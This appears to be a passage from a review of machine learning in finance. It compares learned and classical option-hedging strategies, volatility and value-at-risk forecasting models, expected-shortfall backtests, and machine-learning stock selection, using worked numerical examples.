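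Because of the cube root, costs must rise eightfold to double the width of the band. The formula assumes small costs, and experiments in *Bridging Stochastic Control and Deep Hedging* (2026) confirm that it makes the band too narrow when costs are large. Whalley and Wilmott cite 1994 simulations by Mohamed in which the rule cut costs by roughly 20% relative to the next best of three strategies.

Kumar's version of the formula has S² where the original has S, and uses the cost of a round trip instead of a single trade. Changing S to S² alone would widen the half-width in the example from 0.13 to 0.62. The band would then cover every delta a call can have, from 0 to 1, so the bank would never adjust its hedge. The changes do less harm in Kumar's own tests, because they mostly put risk aversion on a different scale. Kumar's risk aversion of 60 corresponds to about 0.0005 in the original formula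 when bitcoin costs $60,000. But the equivalent risk aversion falls as bitcoin's price rises, so the band isn't quite the one that Whalley and Wilmott derived.

### Bitcoin options: the networks lose

Kumar compared both rules and the plain delta hedge with three networks, using real bitcoin options from the Deribit exchange. In each test episode, a trader sells one option and adjusts the hedge hourly for up to a day, at a round-trip cost of 0.05%. Two of the networks were LSTMs, and the third was an ordinary layered network that took in the last four hours of data. Kumar trained all three to minimise the average loss in the worst 5% of episodes, and added a penalty for trading to two of them. The table gives average results in dollars over 11,546 test episodes from September 2023 to December 2024.

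| Strategy | Profit | Average of worst 5% | Trading cost | Trades per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-Scholes delta | −38.82 | −885.24 | 9.70 | 20.4 |
| Leland | −38.91 | −886.36 | 9.68 | 20.4 |
| Whalley-Wilmott | −30.16 | −864.23 | 7.91 | 2.5 |
| LSTM | −47.34 | −966.23 | 9.97 | 20.4 |
| LSTM with trading penalty | −47.24 | −976.87 | 9.43 | 20.4 |
| Layered network with larger penalty | −50.90 | −994.85 | 9.63 | 20.4 |

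All three networks had a lower average profit and larger tail losses than every classical rule. Kumar writes that they also did worse on every other measure, but the two with a trading penalty had slightly lower costs than the delta and Leland hedges. Leland's rule made almost no difference, as expected from its formula, which raises a volatility of 63% to only about 65% when trading is hourly and costs are this low.

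Kumar's main explanation is that the networks never learned to leave the hedge unchanged. They traded about as often as the delta hedge, even when the penalty was twenty times larger. The inputs may be part of the reason, because the five Kumar lists (the ratio of strike to asset price, time left, implied volatility, the Black-Scholes delta, and whether the option is a call or a put) do not include the current holding. Without it, the layered network could not follow a no-trade rule however long it trained, and the LSTMs could do so only by reconstructing their earlier positions from memory.

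However, overtrading explains little of the gap in profit. The LSTM with a trading penalty earned $17.08 less than the no-trade band, and only $1.52 of that was trading cost. The rest came from holding the wrong amount of bitcoin, which suggests a lack of training data. Kumar had 8,922 training episodes, which came from only about 37 separate days. Aaslund and colleagues' networks did badly even with more than twice as many episodes. Each of Kumar's training steps used 256 episodes, and the loss depended only on the worst 5%, or 13 episodes.

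The test data also cover only 16 days, the first of each month, during a strong rise in the bitcoin price. After allowing for the similarity of options on the same day, Kumar found that the networks did significantly worse than the no-trade band, but the LSTM with a penalty fell just short of being significantly worse than delta. The band had clearly lower costs than delta, but its advantage in profit was not clear. In a calmer period, from January to August 2023, it still had lower costs but made slightly less profit than delta. Kumar also chose the band's risk aversion by inspection, after an earlier value made the band so wide that the strategy traded once per episode.

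### S&P 500 calls: a smaller hedge than delta

Zernikov had more success with real data in *What Does Deep Hedging Actually Learn?* (2026). The hedger owns an S&P 500 call and sells the index short against it, adjusting the position daily for 21 trading days. For each test year from 2015 to 2023, Zernikov trained a reinforcement-learning program on data ending two years earlier and used the year in between to choose among versions. The reward penalises each day's loss in proportion to its size and ignores gains. The benchmark is the Black-Scholes delta calculated with that day's implied volatility, a more demanding test than using past volatility, as most pricing studies do.

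The program usually sold less of the index than Black-Scholes prescribes. The average difference in the hedge ranged from 0.009 in 2017 to 0.052 in 2020. Downside variance, which measures the spread of only bad outcomes, fell significantly in seven of the nine years and was about a third lower on average. Ordinary variance did not fall significantly in any year.

A smaller hedge makes sense because implied volatility tends to rise when the stock market falls. Suppose the asset in the running example drops from 100 to 99. With unchanged volatility, the call loses about 0.52 per unit of price movement. If implied volatility also rises by a quarter of a percentage point, the call regains about 0.05, so it loses only 0.47. A short position of 0.52 units earns more than the hedger needs. The problem appears when the asset rises by 1 and volatility falls by the same quarter point. The call then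 gains 0.47 while the short position loses 0.52. Selling 0.47 units would have balanced both moves. In general, the hedge with the smallest variance is

hedge = Δ + vega · Cov(change in σ, change in S) / Var(change in S)

where vega is the option's sensitivity to implied volatility. For stock indices the covariance is usually negative, which puts the hedge below delta.

The correction fails when volatility does not respond in the usual way. The S&P 500 fell by about 20% in 2022, and on more than half of the days in the test the index and the call both lost value. Rising implied volatility offset very little of the calls' losses. On those days, the program's short position recovered 92% of the average loss on the call, compared with about 101% for the Black-Scholes hedge. The program's reward for the year was significantly worse than the benchmark's, and two further training runs gave the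 same result.

In 2023 option prices followed the index closely and the link with volatility nearly disappeared. Black-Scholes then hedged almost perfectly. The program's results had about 69% more variance than those of Black-Scholes, whose variance was very low, and much of the extra variance came from unexpected gains. The program's downside variance was still lower than that of Black-Scholes.

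Some of the benefit may have come from the rising market rather than from better hedging. Anyone who owns a call and sells too little of the index profits when the market rises, as it did for much of this period. The program's average profit was higher than the benchmark's in every one of the nine years except 2022. Zernikov also set trading costs to zero, so the tests leave out the problem deep hedging was meant to solve.

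Zernikov used data from the year before each test to fit a formula like Hull and White's (2017), which adjusts delta for the way volatility usually responds to price moves. This simpler correction achieved about two fifths of the program's average reduction in downside variance, measured on a logarithmic scale. The program did significantly better than the formula on downside variance in three years and significantly worse in none. On the daily reward that the program was trained on, each significantly outperformed the other twice.

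### Turning the network into a readable rule

Zernikov then looked for a short formula that reproduces the program's hedge. The method, symbolic regression, searches through combinations of simple operations and weighs closeness of fit against length. Zernikov recorded the program's positions across many market states, searched for formulas for the difference from delta, and kept the shortest one whose error in the validation year was within 10% of the best. The formula for 2016 was

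hedge = Δ + σ·(e^m − 2.949)

where m is the forward price of the index divided by the strike, and the result must stay between 0 and 1. For the running option, m is 1 and σ is 0.2, so the hedge is 0.52 − 0.046, or about 0.47. This happens to match the example above with rising volatility. The formula for 2017 was simpler still: delta plus m minus 1.045.

These formulas worked at least as well as the networks they imitated. Compared with Black-Scholes, they had significantly lower downside variance in eight years, against seven for the networks, and significantly better expected shortfall in six years, against one. Perhaps the short formulas left out some of the noise that the networks had learned. But they failed in the same years, with poor rewards in 2022 and high variance in 2023. A risk manager can see why from the 2016 formula, which cuts the hedge by an amount that depends on the level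 of volatility, not on whether volatility is still rising when prices fall.

Aaslund and colleagues made the model easier to follow by replacing the network for each trading date with an ensemble of decision trees. They tested it on simulated paths, with a 30-day option and a cost of 0.1% per trade. For a call, the standard deviation of the final result was 0.58% of the initial asset price for the trees, 0.59% for the networks and 0.56% for Leland's rule. For a put, the networks did noticeably worse, at 0.61% against 0.46% for the trees and 0.42% for Leland's rule. The trees also performed much better than the networks with a tenth of the training data. A person can trace each step in a single tree, but the hedge position is a weighted sum over many trees, so it is harder to understand than Zernikov's one-line formulas. Neither learned method improved much on Leland's rule, which dates from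 1985, though the simulated market had constant volatility, a setting where that rule should do well.

### Hedging with a second option

Trading the underlying asset alone cannot remove the risk that volatility changes independently of the price, so traders also buy or sell another option, which is called delta-vega hedging. Options cost much more to trade than a stock index, and Colombi and colleagues report that extending the no-trade band to delta-vega hedging remains a major challenge. There is no well-established formula for this problem that accounts for trading costs and could serve as a benchmark for a network.

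Researchers trained a reinforcement-learning program to hedge a call option using the underlying asset and a longer-dated option. They simulated a Heston market so that they could compare the program with the delta-vega hedge, which is optimal there when there are no transaction costs. They scored each strategy by its average profit minus a penalty for variance, so higher scores are better.

| Cost of trading the asset | Cost of trading the option | Learned hedge | Delta-vega hedge |
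|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1% | −0.26 | −0.23 |
| 0.01% | 5% | −0.51 | −0.87 |
| 0.05% | 5% | −0.56 | −1.07 |

The formula did slightly better when trading costs were low, but the learned hedge did much better when they were high, mainly because it traded the option about half as much.

Colombi and colleagues then trained the program on 360,000 simulated paths, with Heston parameters fitted to option prices from 2018, and applied it to S&P 500 options from January 2019 to July 2022. The standard deviation of profits was 1.17% of the initial index level for a delta hedge, 0.56% for the delta-vega hedge that traders commonly use, and 0.48% for the learned hedge. Most of the improvement over delta came from adding the second option, which requires no machine learning. The learned hedge had a clearer advantage in the worst 5% of cases, where its average loss was 0.97%, compared with 1.84% for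 delta-vega.

The two delta-vega strategies had almost identical trading costs, so costs cannot explain the difference. The program held more of the second option, 0.77 units on average against 0.70. It had learned this from the Heston model, in which a change in today's variance affects short-dated options more than long-dated ones. The traders' formula assumes that both implied volatilities move by the same amount. A hedge calculated directly from the Heston model might have had the same advantage, but Colombi and colleagues did not test one on market data.

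The benefit was also concentrated in 2020, when the standard deviation was 0.72% for the learned hedge and 1.03% for delta-vega. The learned hedge also had a lower standard deviation in 2019, but a higher one in 2021 and 2022. The 1,193 episodes come from only 15 separate periods of 60 trading days, about four a year, so one crash accounts for much of the result.

### When learning helps

Which strategy does best can depend on how success is measured. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Option Hedging*, compared two learned methods with hedges from the Black-Scholes model, the Heston model and a model with price jumps. They used options on SPY and XOP, exchange-traded funds that hold S&P 500 and energy stocks respectively, in the first quarter of 2020 and the second quarter of 2025. For 28-day options with strikes near the market price, one of the learned methods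 had the lowest trading costs for both funds in both periods. One of the learned methods also had the smallest hedging error for both funds during the 2020 crash, but Black-Scholes had the smallest for both in 2025.

Chen and colleagues also measured how often each hedge ended in a loss. On SPY in 2025, their method designed to limit shortfalls lost money in 76% of cases, compared with 97% for Black-Scholes and 53% for the jump model. This measure counts a one-cent loss the same as a ten-dollar loss. A quarter contains only about three separate 28-day periods, so the rankings could easily change with more data.

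In these studies, learned hedges do reasonably well against the plain delta hedge, especially in volatile markets and when the aim is to limit losses. Their results are less convincing against formulas that correct delta's known faults. Of the four studies that use market data, only Kumar's includes a no-trade band, and in that study the networks lost. The case for learning is strongest where costs are high and no good formula exists, as in delta-vega hedging, but so far the evidence that it saves costs comes from simulation.

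Kumar suggests having the network explicitly decide whether to trade. *Bridging Stochastic Control and Deep Hedging* takes a similar approach by building a no-trade band into the network. Such a network would not have to learn the band from a few thousand episodes, and could use its training to correct the band's width when trading costs are high, where the formula is least accurate.

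## Does machine learning forecast volatility and large losses better than standard models?

Option prices, hedges and loss estimates all depend on a forecast of volatility. Volatility is far easier to forecast than returns, because turbulent days tend to follow turbulent days. Kılıç (2025), in *Linear and Nonlinear Econometric Models versus Machine-Learning Models*, measured the daily realized volatility of the S&P 500 from 1996 to 2025. It averaged 1.00%, and periods of high volatility took weeks to fade. A simple model forecast the next day's volatility with an average squared error of 0.09, while always forecasting the average would have given about 0.45 over the whole sample. This implies an R² of roughly 80%, whereas an R² of 0.5% is already valuable when forecasting monthly stock returns.

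Competition between traders does not make volatility unpredictable. If traders expect a stock to rise next week, they buy it now and the price rises at once. But if they expect it to be volatile, they still don't know whether to buy or sell it. They can buy options on it, but that raises option prices without making the stock less volatile. Standard models already use the persistence of volatility, so to forecast better, machine learning has to find patterns that these models don't capture.

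### GARCH and HAR

GARCH dates from the 1980s. In its simplest version, the variance forecast for the next day is

σ²ₜ₊₁ = ω + α·εₜ² + β·σₜ²

where σₜ² is the variance the model forecast for today, εₜ is today's unexpected return, and ω, α and β are constants fitted to past returns. Suppose they are 0.02, 0.10 and 0.88, with returns in percent. If the model expected a volatility of 1% today and the index falls by 3%, the next day's variance is 0.02 + 0.90 + 0.88 = 1.80, which is a volatility of 1.34%. If later returns are as large as the model expects, the excess variance then shrinks by 2% a day, and half of it remains after about seven weeks.

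This version of GARCH uses only one return per day. If the index drops 3% in the morning and recovers by the close, GARCH treats the day as quiet. The HAR model (heterogeneous autoregressive model), which Corsi proposed in 2009, uses realized volatility instead, which includes the movements within the day. It is an ordinary regression on three averages:

forecast = c + β₁·(last day) + β₅·(average of last 5 days) + β₂₂·(average of last 22 days)

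Suppose the fitted values are c = 0.05, β₁ = 0.40, β₅ = 0.35 and β₂₂ = 0.20. Volatility was 2.0% on the last day, and it averaged 1.4% over the week and 1.0% over the month. The forecast for tomorrow is 0.05 + 0.80 + 0.49 + 0.20 = 1.54%. The last day counts in all three terms, so its total weight is 0.48. Each of the four days before it has a weight of 0.08, and each of the remaining 17 days has 0.009. These falling weights roughly match the slow fading of real volatility, and the model needs only four coefficients to produce them.

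HAR has largely replaced GARCH as the benchmark for realized volatility, according to *A machine learning approach to volatility forecasting* (Christensen, Siggaard and Veliyev, 2022). Later versions of HAR give extra weight to price falls, which tend to raise volatility more than price rises do, or less weight to days when the volatility measurement was noisy.

### Three studies with different winners

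Christensen and colleagues tested penalised regression, tree ensembles and neural networks against several versions of HAR on stocks in the Dow Jones index. They deliberately did little tuning and left the random forest at its default settings. Machine learning still forecast better than HAR, even when the only inputs were HAR's three averages. Its advantage grew with more predictors and at horizons of a week or a month. Adding the extra predictors to HAR improved its forecasts only slightly or made them worse, unless the researchers also added a penalty to limit overfitting.

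Chassot and Audrino (2026), in *HARd to beat*, reached the opposite conclusion with 1,445 US stocks. They tuned their learned models extensively and gave all the models the same information: past realized volatility and the VIX, an index of the implied volatility of S&P 500 options. None of the learned models beat a HAR model refitted every day on the previous 630 trading days, about two and a half years. Of the 6,061 stocks they looked up, they kept only those that traded throughout the nine years of data, which leaves out many troubled companies but affects HAR and its rivals alike.

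Kılıç (revised 2026) added stronger conventional models to the comparison. One is a HAR model with two regimes, such as calm and turbulent. Each regime has its own constant and its own coefficient on the last day's volatility, and the model estimates the probability of being in each. If the calm regime has an 80% probability and a volatility forecast of 1.0%, and the turbulent regime has a 20% probability and a forecast of 2.5%, the combined forecast is 1.3%. Another is ARFIMA, a long-memory model in which the influence of past days fades very slowly. With a memory parameter of 0.4, and ignoring the model's short-run term, the last four days have weights of 0.40, 0.12, 0.064 and 0.042, and the weights of earlier days decline more and more slowly.

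The table gives the average squared error for the S&P 500 from 2006 to 2025. All models used only past volatility, and Kılıç refitted them once a year on all the data since 1996.

| Model | 1 day ahead | 5 days ahead | 22 days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAR | 0.093 | 0.167 | 0.246 |
| Regime-switching HAR | 0.051 | 0.084 | 0.155 |
| Long-memory model | 0.104 | 0.104 | 0.104 |
| Boosted trees | 0.102 | 0.183 | 0.276 |
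| Plain neural network | 0.093 | 0.164 | 0.261 |
| LSTM | 0.103 | 0.178 | 0.270 |

The regime-switching HAR model did best one day ahead, and the long-memory model did best a month ahead. Kılıç found the same general pattern across 40 individual stocks and found no systematic gain from machine learning.

The long-memory result is hard to believe. A forecast for a day next month should be much less accurate than one for tomorrow, yet the model's error is 0.104 at all three horizons. In a version trained on the most recent ten years, the error during the Covid shock of early 2020 was even lower a month ahead (0.783) than a day ahead (1.002). Look-ahead bias would explain this if the month-ahead forecasts had used volatility up to the day before the target.

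The regime-switching model's lead is also surprisingly large. Its error is lower five days ahead than HAR's is one day ahead. Kılıç states that the regime probabilities use only information available on the forecast date, but the errors would also be very low if the program had updated those probabilities with the outcome it was forecasting. Both results need an independent check before anyone relies on them.

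Neither of these models affects the comparison between plain HAR and machine learning. The plain network matched HAR one day ahead, did slightly better five days ahead and did worse a month ahead. The boosted trees and the LSTM did worse than HAR at every horizon.

### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as machine learning. Christensen and colleagues include penalised regression, so if a HAR model with many predictors and penalised coefficients forecasts well, that counts as a success for machine learning. Kılıç used a penalised regression to choose the additional predictors for every model, including HAR. Chassot and Audrino also point out that in Christensen and colleagues' results, random forests beat HAR only when the forests had the larger set of predictors. Once HAR had those predictors too, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

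Adding predictors can also weaken the benchmark. When Kılıç added measures of market stress, interest rates, news sentiment and other daily data, HAR's squared error for forecasts a month ahead rose from 0.246 to 0.384, using a training period that grew each year. The best neural network with the same data had an error of 0.270, about 30% lower than HAR's 0.384. The original HAR, with just three averages, still did better than any of the learned models with the larger set, so comparing only models with the same predictors would exaggerate the advantage of machine learning. The extra data may be more useful for individual stocks, since Christensen and colleagues found that learned models gained substantially from it.

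Chassot and Audrino's main explanation is how often researchers refit HAR. They report that its errors rise substantially if researchers update its coefficients every two or five days instead of daily, and that the best training window is about two and a half to four years. Studies that refitted HAR daily on long windows tended to find it competitive. In a 2023 study, Zhang and colleagues found that some learned models did better than HAR, but they refitted HAR only once every 250 days.

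Refitting probably matters less than Chassot and Audrino's result suggests. One new day among 630 can hardly change four coefficients, so it is unclear why waiting a second day would do much harm. Kılıç found that refitting every quarter instead of every year made little difference to HAR or to the learned models, but did not test daily refitting. Chassot and Audrino's result would be easier to understand if the volatility inputs had also not been updated between refits.

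The result also depends on which conventional model is used for comparison. With a growing training period, the best learned model had a lower squared error than HAR for 20% of Kılıç's 40 stocks one day ahead and for 48% a month ahead. It did not beat the best conventional model for any stock at any horizon. But that comparison includes the two models with doubtful results, so the 20% and 48% are the safer figures.

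Machine learning may have more to offer when one model has to cover many different contracts. *Capturing Heterogeneity: Machine Learning Approaches to Implied Volatility Forecasting* (2026) reports that boosted trees reduced the typical error in month-ahead forecasts of S&P 500 options' implied volatility by 13% compared with a HAR-type benchmark, with the largest gains in periods of stress. The trees sorted the options into groups that behave differently. For example, implied volatility depended more on the previous day's level and less on the monthly average for short-dated options than for long-dated ones. A single HAR equation for all options would miss this difference. A stock index has only one volatility series, so it has no such groups.

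Even clear differences in accuracy may be worth little to an investor. Kılıç calculated how much forecasts would benefit someone who adjusts their stock holding to keep risk constant. A perfect forecast would be worth 4.000% of wealth. HAR's one-day-ahead forecasts were worth 3.907%, and those of the learned models were worth between 3.902% and 3.906%. HAR's month-ahead forecasts were worth 3.739%, compared with 3.715% for the best learned model.

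A risk manager may care more about the direction of a forecast's error than its size. If volatility turns out to be 2%, forecasts of 1% and 3% have the same squared error, but the 1% forecast understates the bank's risk. Kılıç's study and Chassot and Audrino's study also used a score called QLIKE, which penalises the low forecast about four times as heavily as the high one, and their main conclusions did not change. All three studies cover volatility on ordinary days as well as bad ones, so large losses need a separate test.

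### From a volatility forecast to a possible loss

To turn a volatility forecast into a value at risk (VaR), a bank needs to know how large the worst daily losses are relative to the forecast volatility. If returns follow a normal distribution, the 1% VaR is 2.33 times the volatility, so the HAR forecast of 1.54% gives a VaR of 3.58 on a holding worth 100.

Kılıç used filtered historical simulation, which relies on past returns instead of a normal distribution. The program divides each past day's return by the volatility the model had forecast for that day. It then finds the level below which the worst 1% of these scaled returns fall and multiplies it by the latest volatility forecast. If that level is −2.7 and the scaled returns below it average −3.4, the VaR is 4.16 and the expected shortfall (ES) is 5.24.

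This method hides some of the differences between models. If a model always forecasts half the true volatility, its scaled returns are twice as large as they should be, and the two errors cancel. This may help explain why Kılıç's models had such similar results. With a growing training period, daily losses exceeded the 1% VaR on 1.28% of days for HAR, 1.23% for the LSTM and 1.16% for boosted trees. Over about 5,000 test days, the gap between HAR and the LSTM is two or three breaches. Christensen and colleagues also tested VaR forecasts and found that machine learning's advantage was smaller and less often significant than for volatility.

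The usual way to judge whether a year's breaches are too far from the expected 2.5 is Kupiec's test. It compares how likely the count is under the target rate p with how likely it is under the observed rate q:

LR = 2·[N·ln(q/p) + (T − N)·ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))]

where N is the number of breaches in T days and q = N/T. A value above 3.84 would be unusual for a correct model, so the test rejects it. With 250 days and a 1% target, six breaches give 3.55 and seven give 5.50, so it takes seven to reject a model for having too many. A model with a true breach rate of 2% will reach seven in only about 24% of years. With 1,000 days of data the test would catch it nearly four times in five, but by then the bank would have used the model for four years.

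A model can also have the right number of breaches but have them too close together. Ten breaches in a row are much more dangerous than ten spread over four years, because the bank has no time to rebuild its capital. Christoffersen's test therefore checks whether a breach is more likely on the day after another breach. In Kılıç's results, models failed these tests more often in volatile periods, especially 2007–2008 and 2020. Several models had almost no breaches in calm years such as 2017, so a bank that looked only at that year would have learned little about how its model would behave in 2020.

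### An LSTM against GARCH, 2020 to 2024

*Bayesian Modeling for Uncertainty Management in Financial Risk Forecasting and Compliance* (Al Mamun, Devnath and colleagues, 2025) reports a much bigger advantage for machine learning. The study tested daily 5% VaR forecasts for the S&P 500 over 1,257 days from January 2020 to December 2024. A correct model should have had about 63 breaches. The third model in the comparison is a Bayesian model in which the level of the series drifts from day to day.

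| Model | Breaches | Share of days | Kupiec's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 68 | 5.4% | 0.43 |
| Bayesian model | 75 | 6.0% | 2.34 |
| GARCH | 130 | 10.3% | 58.51 |

The 5% target produces far more breaches than a 1% target would, so the test has plenty of data to reject GARCH. It can't distinguish between the other two models, because their difference of seven breaches could easily be due to chance, although the Bayesian model's breaches were significantly clustered.

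This GARCH was probably not a fair benchmark. If scaled returns were roughly normal, a breach rate of 10.3% would mean that its VaR was about 23% too low on average for five years. GARCH raises its forecast after every large return, so it should not stay that far off for so long. A constant error in scale, such as a mistake in converting the volatility forecast into a VaR, is a more likely cause than a slow reaction to Covid. A slow reaction should have clustered the breaches in early 2020, but Christoffersen's test showed no significant clustering.

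The paper also shows signs of carelessness. It says in one place that the Bayesian model had breaches on about 4.8% of days, without clustering, but the results table gives 6.0%, with clustering. In a separate test of volatility forecasts, GARCH's average absolute error and root mean squared error are both 0.0684, which is possible only if every error had the same size.

The LSTM's good result should also be read with caution. The researchers used it to forecast the average return and took the range of possible returns from its past errors. They don't mention rescaling those errors for current volatility. Without that step, the VaR would barely change between a calm day and a turbulent one. Such a VaR can have the right number of breaches over five years and still be useless in a crisis.

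A better test would use the same method to turn GARCH and LSTM forecasts into VaR, as Kılıç did when comparing HAR with other models. In that study, HAR and the learned models had similar breach rates. The gap between 5.4% and 10.3% is therefore weak evidence for machine learning.

### Why expected shortfall is harder to test

The Basel rules for banks' internal models rely mainly on ES, so a good VaR record is not enough. Wang and Yu (2026), in *E-Backtesting Expected Shortfall without Value-at-Risk Forecasts under Time-series Models*, explain why an ES forecast can't be tested by simply counting the losses that exceed it. If a fund reports an ES of 3.36 and its losses exceed that on two days a year, the count is the same whether it loses 4 or 12 on those days.

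ES forecasts are also difficult to score. Squared error is lowest on average when the forecaster reports the mean, and a similar score exists for VaR. No score works this way for ES alone, but one does for VaR and ES together. Most tests of ES therefore also need a VaR forecast, and an error in that forecast can distort the result.

One test that Wang and Yu build on gives each day a score of

max(0, loss − VaR) / [0.01·(ES − VaR)]

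for a 1% tail. If the VaR is correct and the ES is high enough, this score should average no more than 1. With a VaR of 2.93 and an ES of 3.36, a loss of 4.00 scores 249, so one such day in a year of 250 days brings the average to almost exactly 1. A loss of 12 scores about 2,100. One or two days can decide the outcome.

The test works like a series of bets against the bank's forecasts. A supervisor starts with one unit of imaginary money and stakes a small part of it on each day's score. If the forecasts are adequate, the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5%, so the supervisor can check the total every day and act once it reaches 20. But if the VaR is wrong, the supervisor can win on average even when the ES is right. Wang and Yu's version needs no VaR forecast from the bank. It calculates the winnings for every plausible VaR within a GARCH-type model and uses the lowest total.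 This protects the bank from false alarms if the model's assumptions hold, but makes it harder to build up evidence against a bad forecast.

Kılıç scored forecasts of VaR and ES together. One day ahead, with models trained on the previous ten years, plain HAR did significantly better than all five learned models in the study. A month ahead, it did significantly better than only two of them.

*Backtesting High-Dimensional Expected Shortfall* (Du, Escanciano and Pei, 2026) shows that a learned model of the right form can also fail a standard ES test because of errors in estimating it. A penalty used in fitting, for example, deliberately makes coefficients too small, so the forecast errors remain related to the predictors. A test for such a relation may then wrongly indicate that the model has left something out. Testing on later data does not solve this, because the coefficients are still too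 small. Du and colleagues correct for it by removing from the test variable the part that the model's own predictors can explain. In many of their simulations, standard tests rejected good forecasts far too often, and the corrected tests did much better. When they applied the method to forecasts of economic growth, the correction changed some results for Canada from a pass to a failure and others from a failure to a pass.

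## Can machine learning pick which stocks will do better?

An investor who picks stocks needs to know only which ones will do better than others, not whether the market will rise. A model also has far more data for this task than for forecasting the market, because there are thousands of stock returns each month but only one market return.

### The long-short test

At the end of each month, a program forecasts every stock's return for the next month from signals such as its past return and valuation. The researcher ranks the stocks by forecast, buys the top tenth and sells the bottom tenth short, which means borrowing the shares, selling them and buying them back later. The short sales pay for the purchases. A month later the researcher records the profit and starts again with new forecasts.

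With only five stocks, the researcher would buy the top one and short the bottom one.

| Stock | Forecast | Actual return |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0% | −3.0% |
| B | 1.2% | −6.0% |
| C | 0.8% | −4.5% |
| D | 0.5% | −3.5% |
| E | −0.3% | −5.0% |

An investor who buys $100 of A and shorts $100 of E loses $3 on A and gains $5 on E, for a profit of $2 in a month when the average stock fell 4.4%. The forecasts were very poor by the usual measure, with an R² of about −40% against a forecast of zero, because they missed the fall in the market. But the long-short portfolio mostly cancels out the market's movement, so it can profit from a correct ranking even when every forecast is too high.

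The result also depends on how much the researcher puts into each stock. Suppose the top tenth consists of two companies, one worth $90 billion that returns 1% and one worth $10 billion that returns 5%. An equal-weighted portfolio earns 3%, and a value-weighted one, which invests in proportion to market value, earns 1.4%. Equal weighting gives tiny companies as much influence as the largest ones, although a large fund could hardly buy shares in the tiny companies without moving the price.

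### The study that set the pattern

Gu and colleagues used nearly 30,000 US stocks, with more than 6,200 in an average month. The 920 inputs are 94 characteristics of each stock, each of those characteristics multiplied by each of eight economic variables, such as the Treasury bill rate, and 74 industry markers. The table shows results for the test years 1987 to 2016, with value-weighted portfolios and before trading costs. Principal components regression is a linear method that first condenses the 920 inputs into a few combinations.

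| Model | Monthly R² | Long-short return per month | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on three characteristics | 0.16% | 0.94% | 0.61 |
| Elastic net | 0.11% | 0.60% | 0.39 |
| Principal components regression | 0.26% | 1.22% | 0.88 |
| Boosted trees | 0.34% | 0.99% | 0.81 |
| Random forest | 0.33% | 1.62% | 0.98 |
| Neural network, three layers | 0.40% | 2.12% | 1.20 |
| Neural network, four layers | 0.39% | 2.26% | 1.35 |

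Gu and colleagues attribute the advantage of trees and networks to interactions between signals. For example, a price fall last month might predict a rebound for small companies but not for large ones. When they let a regression fit a curve to each signal without adding interactions, its R² was only 0.19%, so curves alone did not account for the improvement. Adding layers to the network helped only up to a point, and five layers did slightly worse than three. All the methods relied on similar signals, mainly recent price trends, then measures of how easily a stock trades and how volatile it is.

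The usual comparison is between the best network, which had 920 inputs and a Sharpe ratio of 1.35, and the simple regression, which had three inputs and a ratio of 0.61. Principal components regression used the same 920 inputs as the network and reached 0.88, so more than a third of the improvement came without trees or networks. According to *What Drives the Performance of Machine Learning Factor Strategies?*, a Systematically Biased newsletter article, a 2025 paper by Esakia and Goltz also found that the number of signals mattered more than the complexity of the model under realistic trading assumptions. For investors who can't sell short, the gain from complexity was not statistically significant.

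The figure of 1.35 also relies on hindsight, because nobody in 1987 knew that four layers would do best. Gu and colleagues tried a fairer rule, choosing a model each year by its R² on the validation data, and got a Sharpe ratio of 1.23. The difference is small compared with the standard error of about 0.19 for a ratio of this size over 30 years. Other design choices may matter more. Timmermann reports in *Overhyped?* that some settings for a model's architecture almost guarantee good forecasts of US stock returns, that others almost guarantee poor ones, and that researchers agree little on which settings to try.

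The networks, at least, still forecast better than linear models by more than chance would easily explain. Their advantage became only marginally significant when Gu and colleagues corrected for the number of models they had compared. The strategy was also risky. The four-layer network's value-weighted portfolio lost 33% in its worst month.

### Would an investor have known which signals to use?

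Most of the 94 characteristics come from academic papers, many of them published after 1987. Researchers wrote about these signals because they had predicted returns in past data, some of which overlaps the test period. A model tested on data from 1990 therefore uses a list that investors didn't have yet, and splitting the data by date does not remove this advantage.

Li, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning from a "Universe" of signals*, built a list that requires no such knowledge. They took 240 items from company accounts and applied 76 standard transformations, such as changes and ratios, to each, which gave 18,113 usable signals. Most of them probably mean nothing. The researchers then trained boosted trees to forecast returns over the next year and tested long-short portfolios from 1987 to 2019. They also tried the method on a stock's returns in each of the past 120 months,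 which also requires little selection.

| Signals and method | Sharpe ratio, equal-weighted | Sharpe ratio, value-weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Published signals, boosted trees (Gu and colleagues) | 1.73 | 0.81 |
| 18,113 accounting signals, boosted trees | 1.02 | 0.30 |
| 18,113 accounting signals, simple ranking rule | 1.60 | 1.17 |
| Past 120 monthly returns, boosted trees | 1.77 | 0.66 |

With the accounting signals, the trees earned 0.95% a month with equal weights and 0.40% with value weights. Both gains were statistically significant but less than half of what Gu and colleagues reported for boosted trees. Neural networks also did much worse than in the earlier study. Poor programming can't explain these weaker results, because the same methods had equal-weighted Sharpe ratios of 2.21 to 2.81 when Li and colleagues gave them a set of published signals.

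Hindsight is probably not the whole explanation either. The accounting signals change once a year and include no price trends, which were the strongest predictors for Gu and colleagues. When Li and colleagues used past returns, including the latest month's, the equal-weighted Sharpe ratio rose to 1.77, about the same as in the earlier study. That strategy lost money after trading costs, while the accounting strategy still made a profit. Li and colleagues also cite an estimate by Chen and Zimmermann (2020) that publication bias accounts for only around 12% of the returns on published signals. If that is right, most published signals were not flukes, and the advantage of a published list is that it narrows the model's search.

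With the simple ranking rule, an investor could have found good accounting signals without such a list. For each of the 18,113 signals, the researchers formed a long-short portfolio and calculated its past return, adjusted for known risk factors. Every year they ranked the signals by how statistically reliable that return had been, bought the portfolios of the top tenth and shorted those of the bottom tenth. This rule ignores interactions, yet it had a value-weighted Sharpe ratio of 1.17, almost four times that of the trees. One likely reason is that it spreads the investment over more than 3,600 signals, so the errors in individual signals largely average out. The trees had to find useful splits among 18,113 signals with only 24 years of annual returns before the first test year.

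### Small companies and recent years

The gap between equal-weighted and value-weighted results suggests that much of the profit comes from small companies. The four-layer network of Gu and colleagues had an equal-weighted Sharpe ratio of 2.45, which fell to 1.69 when they left out companies below the 20th percentile by size on the New York Stock Exchange. Li and colleagues also found significantly stronger performance among small stocks.

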